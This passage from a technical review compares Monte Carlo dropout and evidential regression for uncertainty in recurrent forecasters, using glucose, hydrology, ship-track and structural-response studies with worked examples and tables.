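\beta = a(\alpha-1), \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta}{c-\beta} .
$$

With $\alpha = 3$ and $c = 6$, a noise variance of 2 gives $\beta = 4$ and $\nu = 2$, and a noise variance of 1 gives $\beta = 2$ and $\nu = 0.5$. The extra measurement of the noise variance therefore determines $\beta$ and $\nu$, which the likelihood alone does not.

Recovering the epistemic variance this way requires a good independent model of the noise. For a scanner, that model comes from physics. For glucose, repeated sensor readings could reveal the sensor error but not the effect of unrecorded snacks, which would be counted as epistemic variance. A second limitation is that training fits $c$ to errors on the training data, so the recovered epistemic variance is whatever those errors contain beyond noise. A network that overfits a small dataset makes small training errors, so its epistemic variance could be misleadingly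 small.

Shen and colleagues' remedy addresses sample size by training 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training data, and then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Only the evidential network runs at prediction time. Its epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, and it was among the best methods at detecting unseen images.

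This answers the main objections. The target now depends on the data, and the loss compares one distribution with others instead of with a single outcome, so the negative result on scoring rules does not apply. The spread across subsets can still be too small, because any two subsets share most of their data. For a simple average of $N$ observations, the standard deviation across 80% subsets is only half the true standard error. Shen and colleagues also tested networks that learn from dropout passes instead of retrained models, but such a network would reproduce the faults of the dropout spread.

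These experiments covered only classification. In a regression version, each retrained forecaster would supply a mean and a variance for every window, and the evidential network would fit a normal-inverse-gamma distribution to those pairs. Because the pairs show how much the means differ between forecasters, they would determine $\nu$ as well as the other three parameters. For the glucose data, the subsets should probably leave out whole patients, since neighbouring windows overlap. This version would require training 100 recurrent networks before the evidential one, so training would be much slower, but forecasts would still be fast.

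## Uncertainty over several forecast steps

Many decisions depend on several forecast times together. A power company may need tomorrow's total demand, which is the sum of 24 hourly values. Someone with diabetes may want to know whether their glucose will fall below 70 mg/dL at any point in the next half hour. In both cases, the answer depends on how large each forecast error is and whether the errors tend to go in the same direction.

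Suppose that each of 24 hourly forecasts has a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors of any two hours have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum has 24 variance terms and 24 × 23 = 552 covariance terms:

$$
\operatorname{Var}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{24} y_i\Bigr] = 24 + 552\rho .
$$

| Correlation between hours | Standard deviation of the sum |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 8.9 |
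| 0.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 (fully linked) | 24 |

Assuming independence when the errors are fully linked makes the interval for the total nearly five times too narrow. Assuming full linkage can also understate uncertainty, because it makes the difference between two hours look certain, when independent errors would give that difference a standard deviation of 1.4. If each of six glucose forecasts carries a 5% chance of a level below 70, the chance of at least one low reading is 5% with fully linked errors but 26% with independent ones.

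A program can answer all of these questions from sampled paths. Each path has a value for every forecast time, so the program can add up the values in each path, or check them for a low reading, and compare the results across paths.

### Forecasting all steps at once

A direct forecaster outputs every step together, as the glucose network does with its six values. With Monte Carlo dropout, one pass through such a network gives a complete path, because the same masked network produces every value. If dropout acts just before the final linear layer, and $c_{k,i}$ is the contribution of unit $k$ to the forecast for step $i$, the variance formula for a single output extends to

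$$
\operatorname{Cov}[\hat y_i, \hat y_j] = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k c_{k,i}\,c_{k,j} .
$$

Suppose four units contribute 1.0, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.2 to one step and 0.8, 0.7, −0.2 and −0.1 to the next. With $p = 0.2$, the variances are 0.39 and 0.30 and the covariance is 0.32, so the correlation is 0.94. Dropping any of the first three units moves both forecasts in the same direction.

Training does not fit the correlation between forecast steps to the data. The usual loss sums the squared errors at each step, so the dropout masks affect it only through the variance at each step, and the covariances are a by-product of the weights. An output that predicts noise variance does not supply the covariances either, since it gives one variance per step. Programs that add noise to forecast paths usually draw it independently for each step, which is reasonable for sensor error but not for an unrecorded snack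 that raises glucose for many readings in a row.

A standard evidential layer gives a separate t distribution for each forecast step but no joint distribution across steps. The 24 outputs of Tan and McBeth's evidential network describe six such distributions, but they do not specify whether errors at different steps are independent or fully dependent. If only the total across steps matters, a modeller can avoid this problem by training the network to forecast the total directly.

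### Feeding forecasts back

The alternative is to forecast one step, append the result to the input and repeat. Feeding back only the mean discards uncertainty, because the network treats each earlier forecast as if it were a real observation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) feeds back random samples instead. It uses an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts a mean and a noise variance, and compares two ways of generating a forecast path. One picks a network at random at every step, and the other keeps the same network for the whole path. Both draw new noise at every step.

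Keeping the network fixed along a forecast path suits a process that does not itself change. Each path is then the forecast of one plausible model, as it is with a held dropout mask. Suppose a network forecasts hourly changes, so that the level after 24 hours is the current level plus 24 changes, and lack of knowledge gives each change a standard deviation of 1. The final level has a standard deviation of 24 if a held mask repeats the same error every hour, but about 4.9 if a new mask each hour makes the errors independent. A real mask's error varies with the input, so a held mask will usually give a standard deviation below 24.

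Keeping the network fixed along each path also makes it possible to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A program can run several noisy paths through each network, as the sampling algorithm in *HopCast* (2025) does, and then apply the law of total variance to the paths. If the network changes at every step, each path mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Another method, Infoprop, draws the noise at each step but measures the remaining epistemic uncertainty separately. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Infoprop to restrict paths to regions where the model is sufficiently certain.

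Sampled paths can still become unreliable if they move away from the training data. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted noise variance is arbitrary for such inputs. The value drawn using that variance then becomes an input to the next step.

Kadakol, Deshmukh and Bendre (2026), in *SHAPE*, applied dropout to a GRU that forecasts solar flares and takes its own forecasts as inputs for later steps. To limit error build-up, they split the monthly flare count into a fixed curve for the roughly 11-year solar cycle and a remainder, and fed back only the remainder. They ran 3,000 paths through each of three networks and summed the months into annual totals. They drew new dropout masks every month and added no sampled noise, and both choices tend to understate the uncertainty in the totals.

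Four of the five test years fell inside the 99.73% band, and 2024 fell above it. If the band were right and the years independent, the probability of at least one miss in five years would be about 1%. Kadakol and colleagues say the bands are too narrow because they leave out uncertainty about the height, shape and timing of the cycle. That is probably the main reason, since 2024 was the cycle's peak, but five years are too few to rule out that the masks and the missing noise also contributed.

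### Sampling from an evidential network

An evidential forecaster can also feed samples back, but the modeller has to decide which quantities to draw once per path and which to draw at every step. For example, the network that forecasts hourly changes might output $\alpha = 3$ and one of three pairs of $\nu$ and $\beta$ that give the same likelihood: 20 and 5.71, 2 and 4, or 0.5 and 2. With each pair, the total variance of each change is 3. The table shows the standard deviation of the level after 24 hours.

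| What the program draws | $\nu = 20$ | $\nu = 2$ | $\nu = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it feeds back $\gamma$) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| A new mean and new noise at every step | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| One error in the mean for the whole path, new noise at every step | 12 | 25 | 34 |

In the bottom row, the program shifts the mean at every step by the same number of epistemic standard deviations. This is the evidential counterpart of a held mask, but the program assumes that the errors are fully linked between steps, whereas a held mask lets the error vary with the input.

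In the bottom row, the arbitrary split between aleatoric and epistemic variance changes the width of the prediction interval over 24 steps almost threefold, because epistemic errors add up while noise partly cancels. The split has no effect on the interval for a single step, so one-step data cannot show which column is right. A modeller could only calibrate the settings afterwards, by choosing those whose sampled totals fit held-out 24-hour outcomes.

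In *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025), the dropout and ensemble baselines each generate 30 candidate paths for a moving object. Some common scores count only the candidate closest to the true path, which unfairly favors methods that generate more candidates, even if their uncertainty estimates are no better.

### Multivariate evidential regression

Meinert and Lavin extend the evidential layer so that it outputs covariances. For $n$ forecast steps, the unknown mean is a vector $\mu$ and the unknown noise is a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, with

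$$
\Sigma \sim \mathcal W^{-1}(\Psi, \eta), \qquad \mu \mid \Sigma \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\gamma, \frac{\Sigma}{\nu}\right).
$$

Here $\mathcal W^{-1}$ is the inverse-Wishart distribution, which generalises the inverse-gamma distribution to covariance matrices. The vector $\gamma$ holds the $n$ forecasts, and $\eta$ replaces $2\alpha$ as the number of imagined observations behind the noise estimate. Averaging over $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ gives a multivariate t distribution, and each sample from it is a whole path.

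The likelihood still does not determine $\nu$ and $\Psi$ separately. Meinert and Lavin therefore set $\eta = r\nu$, where the modeller chooses the constant $r$, and drop the evidence penalty. The network then needs $n(n+3)/2 + 1$ outputs. For the six glucose steps, this is 28 outputs, compared with 24 for the separate distributions. For 24 steps, it is 325 compared with 96.

The method has several limits for forecasting:

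- The epistemic covariance is the noise covariance divided by $\nu$, so both have the same correlations. The layer cannot represent independent sensor errors together with model errors that persist from step to step.
- One value of $\nu$ covers all the steps, so the epistemic share of the variance is the same at the first hour and the last.
- The choice of $r$ sets the overall balance. Raising it from 1 to 10 makes the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance ten times larger for the same $\eta$.
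- The average noise covariance exists only if $\eta > n+1$. A 24-step forecaster must therefore report more than 25 imagined observations, however little data it has seen.

Meinert and Lavin tested the method on 300 points scattered around a circle, with the two coordinates as the targets. They trained 100 networks, and $\eta$ tended to fall where data were sparse, as it should, but it didn't in every network. Smaller samples led to serious overfitting. The experiment involved no forecasting, so the method's value for a recurrent forecaster is still unknown.

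### Remaining time in a business process

Mustroph and colleagues forecast how a business process will continue, for example which steps a loan application has left and how long each will take. The predicted remaining time is the sum of the predicted gaps between events, so errors in the same direction add up here too.

To generate one path, the program draws a dropout mask and keeps it fixed while the encoder LSTM reads the events so far. The decoder LSTM then predicts a mean and a variance for the time to the next event, and scores for the event's type. The program samples a time and a type from these predictions, feeds them back into the decoder, and continues until it draws an end marker or reaches a maximum length. It generates 1,000 paths per case. The sampling algorithm redraws the decoder's mask for each event, which weakens the correlation between errors at different steps, although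 Mustroph and colleagues describe the network as using the same mask at every step.

They tested the model on four real event logs and one artificial one, with 20% of the cases held out. To check calibration, they computed the share of sampled remaining times at or below the actual one. If the model is well calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the results for the configuration they judged best overall, with errors reported as mean absolute errors in the remaining time.

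| Event log | Error, single most likely path | Error, mean of sampled paths | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | 11.76 days | 9.58 days | Samples too widely spread |
| Sepsis patients | 34.50 days | 31.18 days | Actual time often above the largest samples |
| Loan applications | 10.73 days | 10.62 days | Actual time often above the largest samples |
| Virus tests | 170.87 s | 170.44 s | Actual time often below almost all samples |
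| Repair shop (artificial) | 0.73 days | 0.78 days | Actual time often near the 20th percentile |

Averaging the sampled paths lowered the error on four of the five logs, though only slightly on two of them. The calibration results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the predictions are well calibrated. With a calibrated model, the actual time would exceed all 1,000 samples in only about one case in 1,000.

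The redrawn masks could help explain why the samples fall short for sepsis patients and loans, but they cannot explain the excessive spread for the help desk. Training may also contribute. The network was trained on sequences of five future events, while the average loan case has 38, so many test paths are far longer than the sequences it was trained on. An experiment that changed only the decoder's masks would show how much they matter.

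When Mustroph and colleagues replaced the normal noise distribution with a log-normal one, which rules out negative times, the sampled paths' error on the help desk log rose to 5,790 days. A few extreme draws became enormous when the program converted them back from logarithms, and they dominated the average. On the artificial log, whose times come from a log-normal distribution, the error fell to 0.46 days.

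The loan data also offer some support for forecasting the total directly. In earlier work, SuTraN, a transformer (a non-recurrent network) with a separate output for the remaining time, had an error of 5.5 days, compared with 10.6 days for the sampled paths. The two studies used different networks and data splits, so the separate output may not explain the whole difference.

### How buildings respond to earthquakes and wind

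The structural-response models of Atila and Spence and of Sapkota and colleagues receive the full record of ground motion or wind as input. Their LSTMs can therefore output the building's response at every moment without feeding predictions back in. In both models, each dropout pass keeps one mask for the whole sequence and produces a complete response history.

Atila and Spence simulate 60 seconds of motion in 12,000 steps, which they compress into a shorter series of wavelet coefficients. They run 50 passes but keep only the mean and total variance of each coefficient, which discards the correlations between coefficients. To rebuild a path, they draw a single number $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and set every coefficient to its mean plus $\epsilon$ standard deviations. Reusing one number keeps the curves smooth but makes the errors fully correlated over time and between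 the network's outputs.

The assumption affects the uncertainty even at a single moment, because each displacement combines several coefficients. It matters more for the difference in displacement between neighbouring floors, which engineers use to assess damage. If each floor's displacement has a standard deviation of 2 cm, the standard deviation of the difference is zero when the errors are perfectly correlated and 2.8 cm when they are independent. It would have been better to keep the original 50 passes, which contained the dropout model's estimate of these correlations, and make a separate assumption about the noise.

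In example plots for two floors of the 40-storey building, chosen to have typical errors, the true displacement was inside the 95% interval most of the time. Atila and Spence give no coverage figure for the whole test set.

Sapkota and colleagues keep all 100 passes as whole histories and compute other quantities from each one. In a 37-storey frame under wind load, the strain in a ground-floor column was much more uncertain than the displacements of whole floors. Separate error bands for each floor could not have revealed this, because strain is sensitive to small changes in displacement. But the histories include no noise and vary only in the final layer, so they may well be too similar. Sapkota and colleagues plot 95% bands but don't count how often the true response falls inside them, although their 200 simulated test cases for this building would make that easy.

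## How the two methods respond to unseen inputs

A deployed forecasting model will eventually receive sequences unlike its training data, and its epistemic uncertainty should rise when it does. Whether it can rise depends first on how the sequences differ from that data.

### What the window contains

| Unseen sequence | Glucose example | Detectable from the window? |
|---|---|---|
| Values beyond the training range | A reading of 450 mg/dL when the training data stop at 400 | Yes |
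| Familiar values in a new order | Jumps between 90 and 180 mg/dL every five minutes | Yes |
| Failed sensor | 36 identical readings, or a slow drift away from the true level | Identical readings yes, slow drift often not |
| Changed relation between past and future | A switch to a faster-acting insulin | Not until the readings show its effects |

A program can catch the reading of 450 by comparing each value with the training maximum. That check would miss the jumps between 90 and 180 because both values are ordinary. Catching them requires a function of several readings.

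An uncertainty score computed from the input can't detect a change that doesn't affect the input. For example, if a patient switches insulin and the input windows have the same distribution just before and after the switch, any score computed from them also has the same distribution, so its AUROC for detecting the switch is exactly 0.5. Random dropout masks don't help, because they carry no information about the patient. Once the new insulin has acted for an hour or two, the change appears in the window as familiar values in a new order, with glucose falling unusually fast after each dose.

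Until then, only the outcomes provide evidence of a change. If a forecaster's 90% intervals are calibrated and its errors are independent, the chance that five or more of the next ten outcomes fall outside their intervals is about 0.2%. A program that counts such misses can therefore detect a change that neither uncertainty estimate can, though only after some bad forecasts.

In a recurrent forecaster, an evidential layer computes its four parameters from the last hidden state, and a dropout layer placed after the LSTM also uses only that state. Two input windows that produce the same hidden state therefore get the same uncertainty, however different they are. Training shapes the hidden state to forecast glucose, so it need not retain what is unusual about the input. If heart rate contributed little to the training forecasts, a broken heart-rate sensor will barely change the hidden state.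 This insensitivity is harmless at rest but may matter during hard exercise, which the training data hardly cover.

### The limits set by the hidden state

The following limits come from the network's equations, not from experiments. The entries of a GRU's hidden state stay between −1 and 1, as an LSTM's do, provided that the state starts at zero, since each new state is a weighted average of the old state and a tanh. If a linear layer computes an output from the hidden state, then for every possible input

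$$
b - B \;\le\; b+\sum_k w_k h_k \;\le\; b+B, \qquad B = \sum_k |w_k| .
$$

With dropout just before this layer, the standard deviation across passes is again at most $\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}\sum_k w_k^2}$. If the masks act only inside the recurrent layers, every pass still gives an output between $b-B$ and $b+B$, so the standard deviation is at most $B$. In an evidential layer, the raw outputs behind $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have bounds of the same form. After softplus, each parameter therefore has a smallest and a largest possible value, so the epistemic variance $\beta/(\nu(\alpha-1))$ has a maximum too.

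The dropout ceiling is much lower than the evidential one. With 128 units, output weights that all have size 0.05, $b = 0$ and $p = 0.2$, the dropout spread cannot exceed 0.28 standardised units, or 14 mg/dL if glucose has a standard deviation of 50. For an evidential layer with the same units, weights and $b$, $B = 6.4$, and $\nu$, $\alpha-1$ and $\beta$ each lie between 0.0017 and 6.4. The epistemic standard deviation is therefore at most about 1,500 standardised units. The dropout ceiling is low enough to matter in practice, but no useful forecaster would come near the evidential one.

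The glucose network has another layer between the LSTM and the output, which changes the constants but not the conclusion, because a continuous function of bounded numbers is also bounded. The limits do not apply to networks that also pass the raw readings directly to the output layer, or to the feed-forward ReLU networks that researchers often use for demonstrations, where activations can grow in proportion to the input. An evidential network's rising uncertainty outside the training range of a cubic curve is therefore weak evidence about how an LSTM's uncertainty will behave.

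For the evidential layer, saturation is a more serious problem than the ceiling. As a reading becomes more extreme, each gate it affects approaches 0 or 1 and each candidate value approaches −1 or 1. Beyond some point, a larger reading barely changes the hidden state, so readings of 1,000 and 10,000 mg/dL produce practically the same spread and evidence.

An extreme reading can change the cell state less than an ordinary one. Suppose the input gate for one cell is $\operatorname{sig}(2-3x)$, where $x$ is standardised glucose. At $x = 1$ the gate is 0.27, but at $x = 4$ it is 0.00005, so the reading adds almost nothing to the cell state. If the forget gate stays near 1, the cell state stays close to its previous value, which may well be a familiar state with plenty of evidence.

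Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, observed both the ceiling and the closed gates in forecasts of river flow. They trained five LSTMs with 64 units each on 196 Swiss catchments and calculated from the output weights that the forecasts could not exceed 73 mm per day on average. The training data contained 66 days above that limit, including a flood of 183 mm. They then replaced the rainfall on very wet days in the test period with estimates for rare storms.

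The highest forecast was 60 mm, for a one-day storm of 304 mm. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for three or five days did not produce a higher forecast. In the three catchments with the strongest response, a 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than a 50-year storm, but the forecast was only 6% higher. With a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model, the forecast was 51% higher.

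Saturated cell states explained only part of this. During one-day storms, at least about a quarter of the cells stayed unsaturated, and heavier rain barely changed that share. In most of these storms, the input gates kept the rain out of the cell state or the forget gates erased most of the stored history. A network with 256 units reached 75 mm. Adding catchments from the United States to its training data raised this to 110 mm, still far below the largest flood in the enlarged training set, 299 mm. Replacing the last tanh with softplus, which has no upper limit, made training unstable.

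Baste and colleagues changed only the rainfall, so the other weather inputs did not quite match it, and they measured forecasts, not uncertainty. But their networks had a dropout layer with $p = 0.4$ before the output, so we can roughly calculate the uncertainty it could produce. If the 64 output weights had equal sizes and the constant term were zero, Monte Carlo dropout at that layer could not give a spread above 7.5 mm. The forecast for the 183 mm flood would be at least 110 mm too low. Unequal weights would raise the 7.5 mm limit somewhat.

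Data preparation can impose a similar limit before inputs reach the network. *ProbFM* (2026) trains a one-layer LSTM with an evidential output on data up to 2023 and tests it on data from 2024 onwards. It clips the values in each series at the 1st and 99th percentiles of that series' training data. If it also clips test inputs this way, a value ten times larger than any in training reaches the network as an ordinary high value, and no uncertainty estimate computed afterwards can reflect how extreme the original was. The design also limits $\gamma$ to between −3 and 3 standardised units. These limits make training more stable, but anyone who uses them should check the raw values separately.

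### Gaps in the training data

An input can also be unfamiliar without being extreme. Djupskås and colleagues tested such a case by removing all training points between −0.5 and 0.5 from a dataset with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3. Their curve was a sine wave plus a random quadratic, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 in one version and 0.2 in a second.

As data accumulated, the dropout network, the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network all fitted the curve better, including inside the gap. The intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network widened in the gap, but the dropout spread was nearly constant, and in places it was narrower there than where data were plentiful.

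The two-dimensional test gave the same result. The target was a smooth surface with rapid ripples in the middle, and the training points all came from outside a central circle, so neither model could have predicted the ripples. The Gaussian process was trained on 500 points and the dropout network on 10,000, chosen so that both fitted the training region about equally well. The Gaussian process was more uncertain inside the circle, while the dropout network's predictions had the same spread there as elsewhere, despite large errors inside the circle.

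Combining networks trained from different random seeds helped considerably. The pooled forecasts were more uncertain in the gap and beyond the data, much like those of the Bayesian methods. The law of total variance explains why: the pooled variance is the average dropout variance plus the variance of the networks' mean forecasts. Suppose three networks each have a dropout variance of 16:

| Region | Mean forecasts | Pooled variance | Standard deviation |
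|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful data | 119, 120, 121 | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| Gap | 100, 120, 140 | 282.7 | 16.8 |

The increase comes entirely from disagreement between separately trained networks, not from dropout. When Djupskås and colleagues trained the networks without dropout, the pooled profile came even closer to the Bayesian ones. The remedy is in effect an ensemble, and it requires training several networks.

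In the comparison by Djupskås and colleagues, the dropout network used ReLU units while the Bayesian network used tanh. *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that ReLU units make a model's uncertainty estimates poor on unseen inputs, whichever method produces them. Some of the difference between the two networks may therefore come from the units rather than from dropout.

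An image experiment supports this suspicion. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) trained classifiers on handwritten zeros and ones, then tested them on images that blended a zero into a one and on images that continued the same change past both ends. Every method gave uncertain predictions for the blends. Past the ends, the Gaussian process's predictions were uncertain, but those of dropout and two Bayesian neural networks were confident. One of these networks sampled its weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much more thorough method than dropout. Confident extrapolation is therefore not unique to dropout, at least in classification.

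The objection to ReLU units doesn't apply directly to an LSTM, which has none. Its tanh and gate functions level off, so it has the saturation problem instead. These small feed-forward tests are good reason to distrust the spread of dropout predictions, but they cannot establish how that spread behaves in a recurrent forecaster.

### Withheld regions and groups

The best evidence from recurrent models is more favourable to dropout. In *Evaluating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties of time series deep learning models*, Fang, Shen and Kifer (2019) trained an LSTM with dropout and a noise output to predict satellite-measured soil moisture from weather and land characteristics. They divided the continental United States into 18 river basins, trained a model on each basin and applied each model to the rest of the country.

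The dropout spread was smallest inside the training basin, somewhat larger in neighbouring basins and much larger further away. The inputs did not include location, so the network must have responded to differences in soil, climate or weather. Rotating the training basin strengthens the design because if the spread were simply large wherever the soil is wet, for instance, it would be large there whichever basin the model was trained on.

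Dropout responds here but not in the gap of a curve, possibly because the training penalty on the spread acts only at the training inputs. The spread can then be larger wherever the network uses its units in a different combination. A distant basin can easily produce a new combination because its inputs include dozens of days of weather and several soil properties, whereas with a single input, the units active in the gap are largely those active on either side of it. A recurrent test that varied the number of inputs could check this conjecture.

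Fang and colleagues map the basin results but do not report how well the spread separated familiar from unfamiliar places, or whether it matched the size of errors there. Their calibration results come from a different test, in which they trained on one year of data from the whole country, chose a dropout rate of 0.6 to match the errors in the second year, and tested on the third. The combined uncertainty then followed the errors closely, but that test contained no unfamiliar regions.

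A fuller study by Fang, Kifer and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating the Potential and Challenges of an Uncertainty Quantification Method*, confirmed that the dropout term responds to dissimilar land, but found that the noise output could be unreliable when training and test data differed in character. This makes sense because the model learns to predict noise from its errors on familiar inputs. An interval in a new region can therefore be too narrow even if the dropout term has grown. The study also found that noise in the data affects the dropout term, so the dropout term and the noise output are correlated.

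Evidential regression did much worse in a test by Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models*. Their main dataset was 29 series of weekly industrial gas demand over seven years, which they divided into groups of low, medium and high variability. They trained each method on the full data and again with 98% or 100% of one group removed, then checked whether epistemic uncertainty rose for that group. They also ran the test on artificial series, making eight variants in all. The scores below are for gas demand with nothing removed, except the last column, which covers all the removal tests.

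| Method | RMSE | NLL | Coverage (target 95.65%) | Removal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.23 | −0.51 | 94.9% | Failed for the high-variability group |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.22 | −0.55 | 94.9% | Passed almost all |
| Ensemble | 0.22 | −0.57 | 95.1% | Passed almost all |
| Evidential regression | 0.22 | −0.55 | 94.4% | Failed almost all |

On complete data, the evidential network was as accurate and as well calibrated as the dropout network. Only its epistemic estimate failed. The scoring formula helps to explain this. Pasini and colleagues measured relative epistemic uncertainty as

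$$
I = -\ln\left(1+\frac{\sigma_{\text{al}}}{\sigma_{\text{ep}}}\right),
$$

where the two sigmas are the aleatoric and epistemic standard deviations. With the usual evidential formulas, their ratio is $\sqrt\nu$, so the score depends on $\nu$ alone. It is −0.88 for $\nu = 2$ and −0.53 for $\nu = 0.5$. The test thus measures exactly the quantity that the likelihood leaves undetermined.

The loss also contains no term for unfamiliar inputs. Amini and colleagues present this as an advantage over prior networks, a related family of classifiers that needs examples of unfamiliar data during training. But it also means that nothing in the loss directly lowers $\nu$ for a group missing from the training data. Shen and colleagues found that evidential classifiers often detect unseen images well, but those images come from other datasets. A missing group of gas customers probably resembles the remaining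 groups much more closely.

Pasini and colleagues acknowledge that poor settings may have caused the evidential method to fail, even though they tuned those settings. Dropout did not fully succeed either, since all the methods had small test scores when the low-variability group was missing. Removing 98% of a group had about the same effect as removing all of it, perhaps because similar examples in the other groups still supported the forecasts.

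The study's conclusions rest on two rank tests, which can detect a very small shift when the sample is large. The statistic for one of them, the Mann–Whitney test, equals AUROC times the number of pairs compared, so the study could have used the same calculations to report how large the shifts were. The study is good evidence against trusting an untested evidential estimate. It is a less direct guide to LSTMs, because the networks took past demand as a list of features and the paper describes no recurrent layers.

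### Ships off their usual routes

The closest counterpart for an evidential LSTM is a study of ships in the Baltic. In *Leveraging Graph and Deep Learning Uncertainties to Detect Anomalous Trajectories*, Singh, Fowdur and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder-decoder LSTM to predict a ship's next position, course and speed from ten readings a minute apart. They made two artificial tracks by shifting the coordinates of a real track between Rostock and Gedser to either side.

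The epistemic uncertainty jumped on both shifted tracks for all four outputs, including course and speed, although the shifted ships had the same course and speed as the real one. The forecasts stayed close to the shifted tracks, so the uncertainty rose without a matching rise in error. That is reasonable for an estimate of unfamiliarity, but using it to predict errors would produce false alarms.

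A simpler possible explanation for the jumps is that the network responded to a sudden change of lane label rather than to the unfamiliar positions. Each input included a label for the nearest shipping lane, and a shifted ship may receive another lane's label or the label for outliers. Singh and colleagues say that such changes can produce jumps. Removing the label would test this, but without lane labels, more than 80% of the evidential network's predicted positions were at least 30 km from the truth.

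The test for anomalies in real traffic divides the smallest uncertainty in a run of 30 forecasts by the largest and flags the run if the ratio falls below a threshold of 0.7 or 0.4. Because it detects changes in uncertainty, the test misses a ship that stays in unfamiliar water for the whole run with constant high uncertainty, which gives a ratio of 1.

At the same thresholds, a similar network that used Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes flagged many more tracks than the evidential network. Sampling error, rather than greater sensitivity, could explain the difference. With 50 passes, each estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 10%. Among 30 such estimates of the same true spread, the smallest is typically about 20% too low and the largest about 20% too high, so the ratio of smallest to largest is about 0.67. If the program draws new masks for each forecast, it will flag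 many runs at the 0.7 threshold even when the true spread never changes. If it compares variances instead, the ratio is about 0.43, close to the stricter threshold. An evidential network has no sampling error, which is an advantage for this kind of rule.

Singh and colleagues mapped anomalies using epistemic uncertainty from the evidential network but aleatoric uncertainty from the dropout network, so the maps do not compare the same kind of uncertainty. They also had no verified list of anomalous tracks, so they could not calculate detection or false-alarm rates.

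Singh and colleagues trained their networks only on cargo ships, tankers and passenger ships, then applied them to every ship type. At the lower threshold, both methods flagged fewer runs for the three training types than for the others. But fishing boats and other small craft turn more often and are harder to predict, so the difference may reflect their movements rather than their absence from training. Training a second network on the other types and testing both networks on all ships would separate these explanations, much as rotating the training basin did for soil moisture.

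## A direct comparison on blood glucose forecasting

Tan and McBeth tested Monte Carlo dropout and evidential regression on the same patients, using the same three networks, two recurrent and one transformer. The evidential models had much better uncertainty estimates, but the two groups of models also differed in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from evidential regression itself.

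### Earlier glucose forecasters

*Personalized blood glucose prediction for Type 1 diabetes using evidential deep learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier evidential model for glucose. Three bidirectional GRU layers process the input window, an attention layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden states, and an evidential layer outputs the four parameters. For 12 people with type 1 diabetes, the model's root mean squared error was 18.6 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 31.1 mg/dL at 60 minutes, lower than any baseline's.

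Zhu (2022) describes the tests in more detail in *Deep Learning in Diabetes Management*. Removing the attention layer or the pretraining on other patients raised the error slightly. Zhu did not remove the evidential layer, so the experiment does not measure its effect on accuracy.

The main test of the uncertainty estimate was a low-glucose warning. The program subtracts up to one epistemic standard deviation from the forecast and warns if the result is below 70 mg/dL. At 30 minutes it caught 84% of low readings, and 66% of its warnings were correct. A convolutional recurrent network caught 44%, with 70% of its warnings correct. However, it warned only when the forecast itself was below 70 mg/dL. Subtracting any margin catches more low readings, so a fairer baseline would have subtracted a fixed amount from every forecast. Zhu reports no calibration measure.

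Predicting the noise was already an established option in glucose forecasting when Tan and McBeth designed their comparison. *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* used a Gaussian to estimate the certainty of forecasts 30 and 60 minutes ahead, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*. Sergazinov, Armandpour and Gaynanova (2022), in *Gluformer*, used a transformer to predict a mixture of distributions.

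### The experiment and its results

The data come from 25 people who wore a glucose sensor and a smartwatch for at least 14 days of ordinary life. Hidalgo, Alvarado and colleagues (2024) note in *HUPA-UCM diabetes dataset* that participants estimated the carbohydrates in their own meals, which adds noise that no forecaster can remove.

The fourth signal in each three-hour window is heart rate, steps, calories burned or background insulin. The networks forecast the next 6 or 12 glucose values, which cover 30 or 60 minutes. Tan and McBeth split the data by time, so the test windows come later than the training windows, but the same 25 people appear in both sets.

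They trained an LSTM, a GRU and a transformer, each in ordinary, dropout and evidential versions. They also fitted Bayesian ridge regression, a linear model whose predictive variance is a constant noise estimate plus a term for uncertainty about the weights. The table shows results for 60-minute forecasts with heart rate as the fourth signal. The last column is the area under the precision–recall curve for glucose below 70 mg/dL, which measures how well the predicted probabilities pick out low readings (1 is perfect).

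| Model | Mean relative error | Calibration error | Rank correlation with error | Low-glucose detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, dropout | 8.97% | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, evidential | 8.32% | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| GRU, dropout | 8.94% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| GRU, evidential | 8.26% | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, dropout | 8.77% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, evidential | 8.11% | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
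| Bayesian ridge | 10.10% | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

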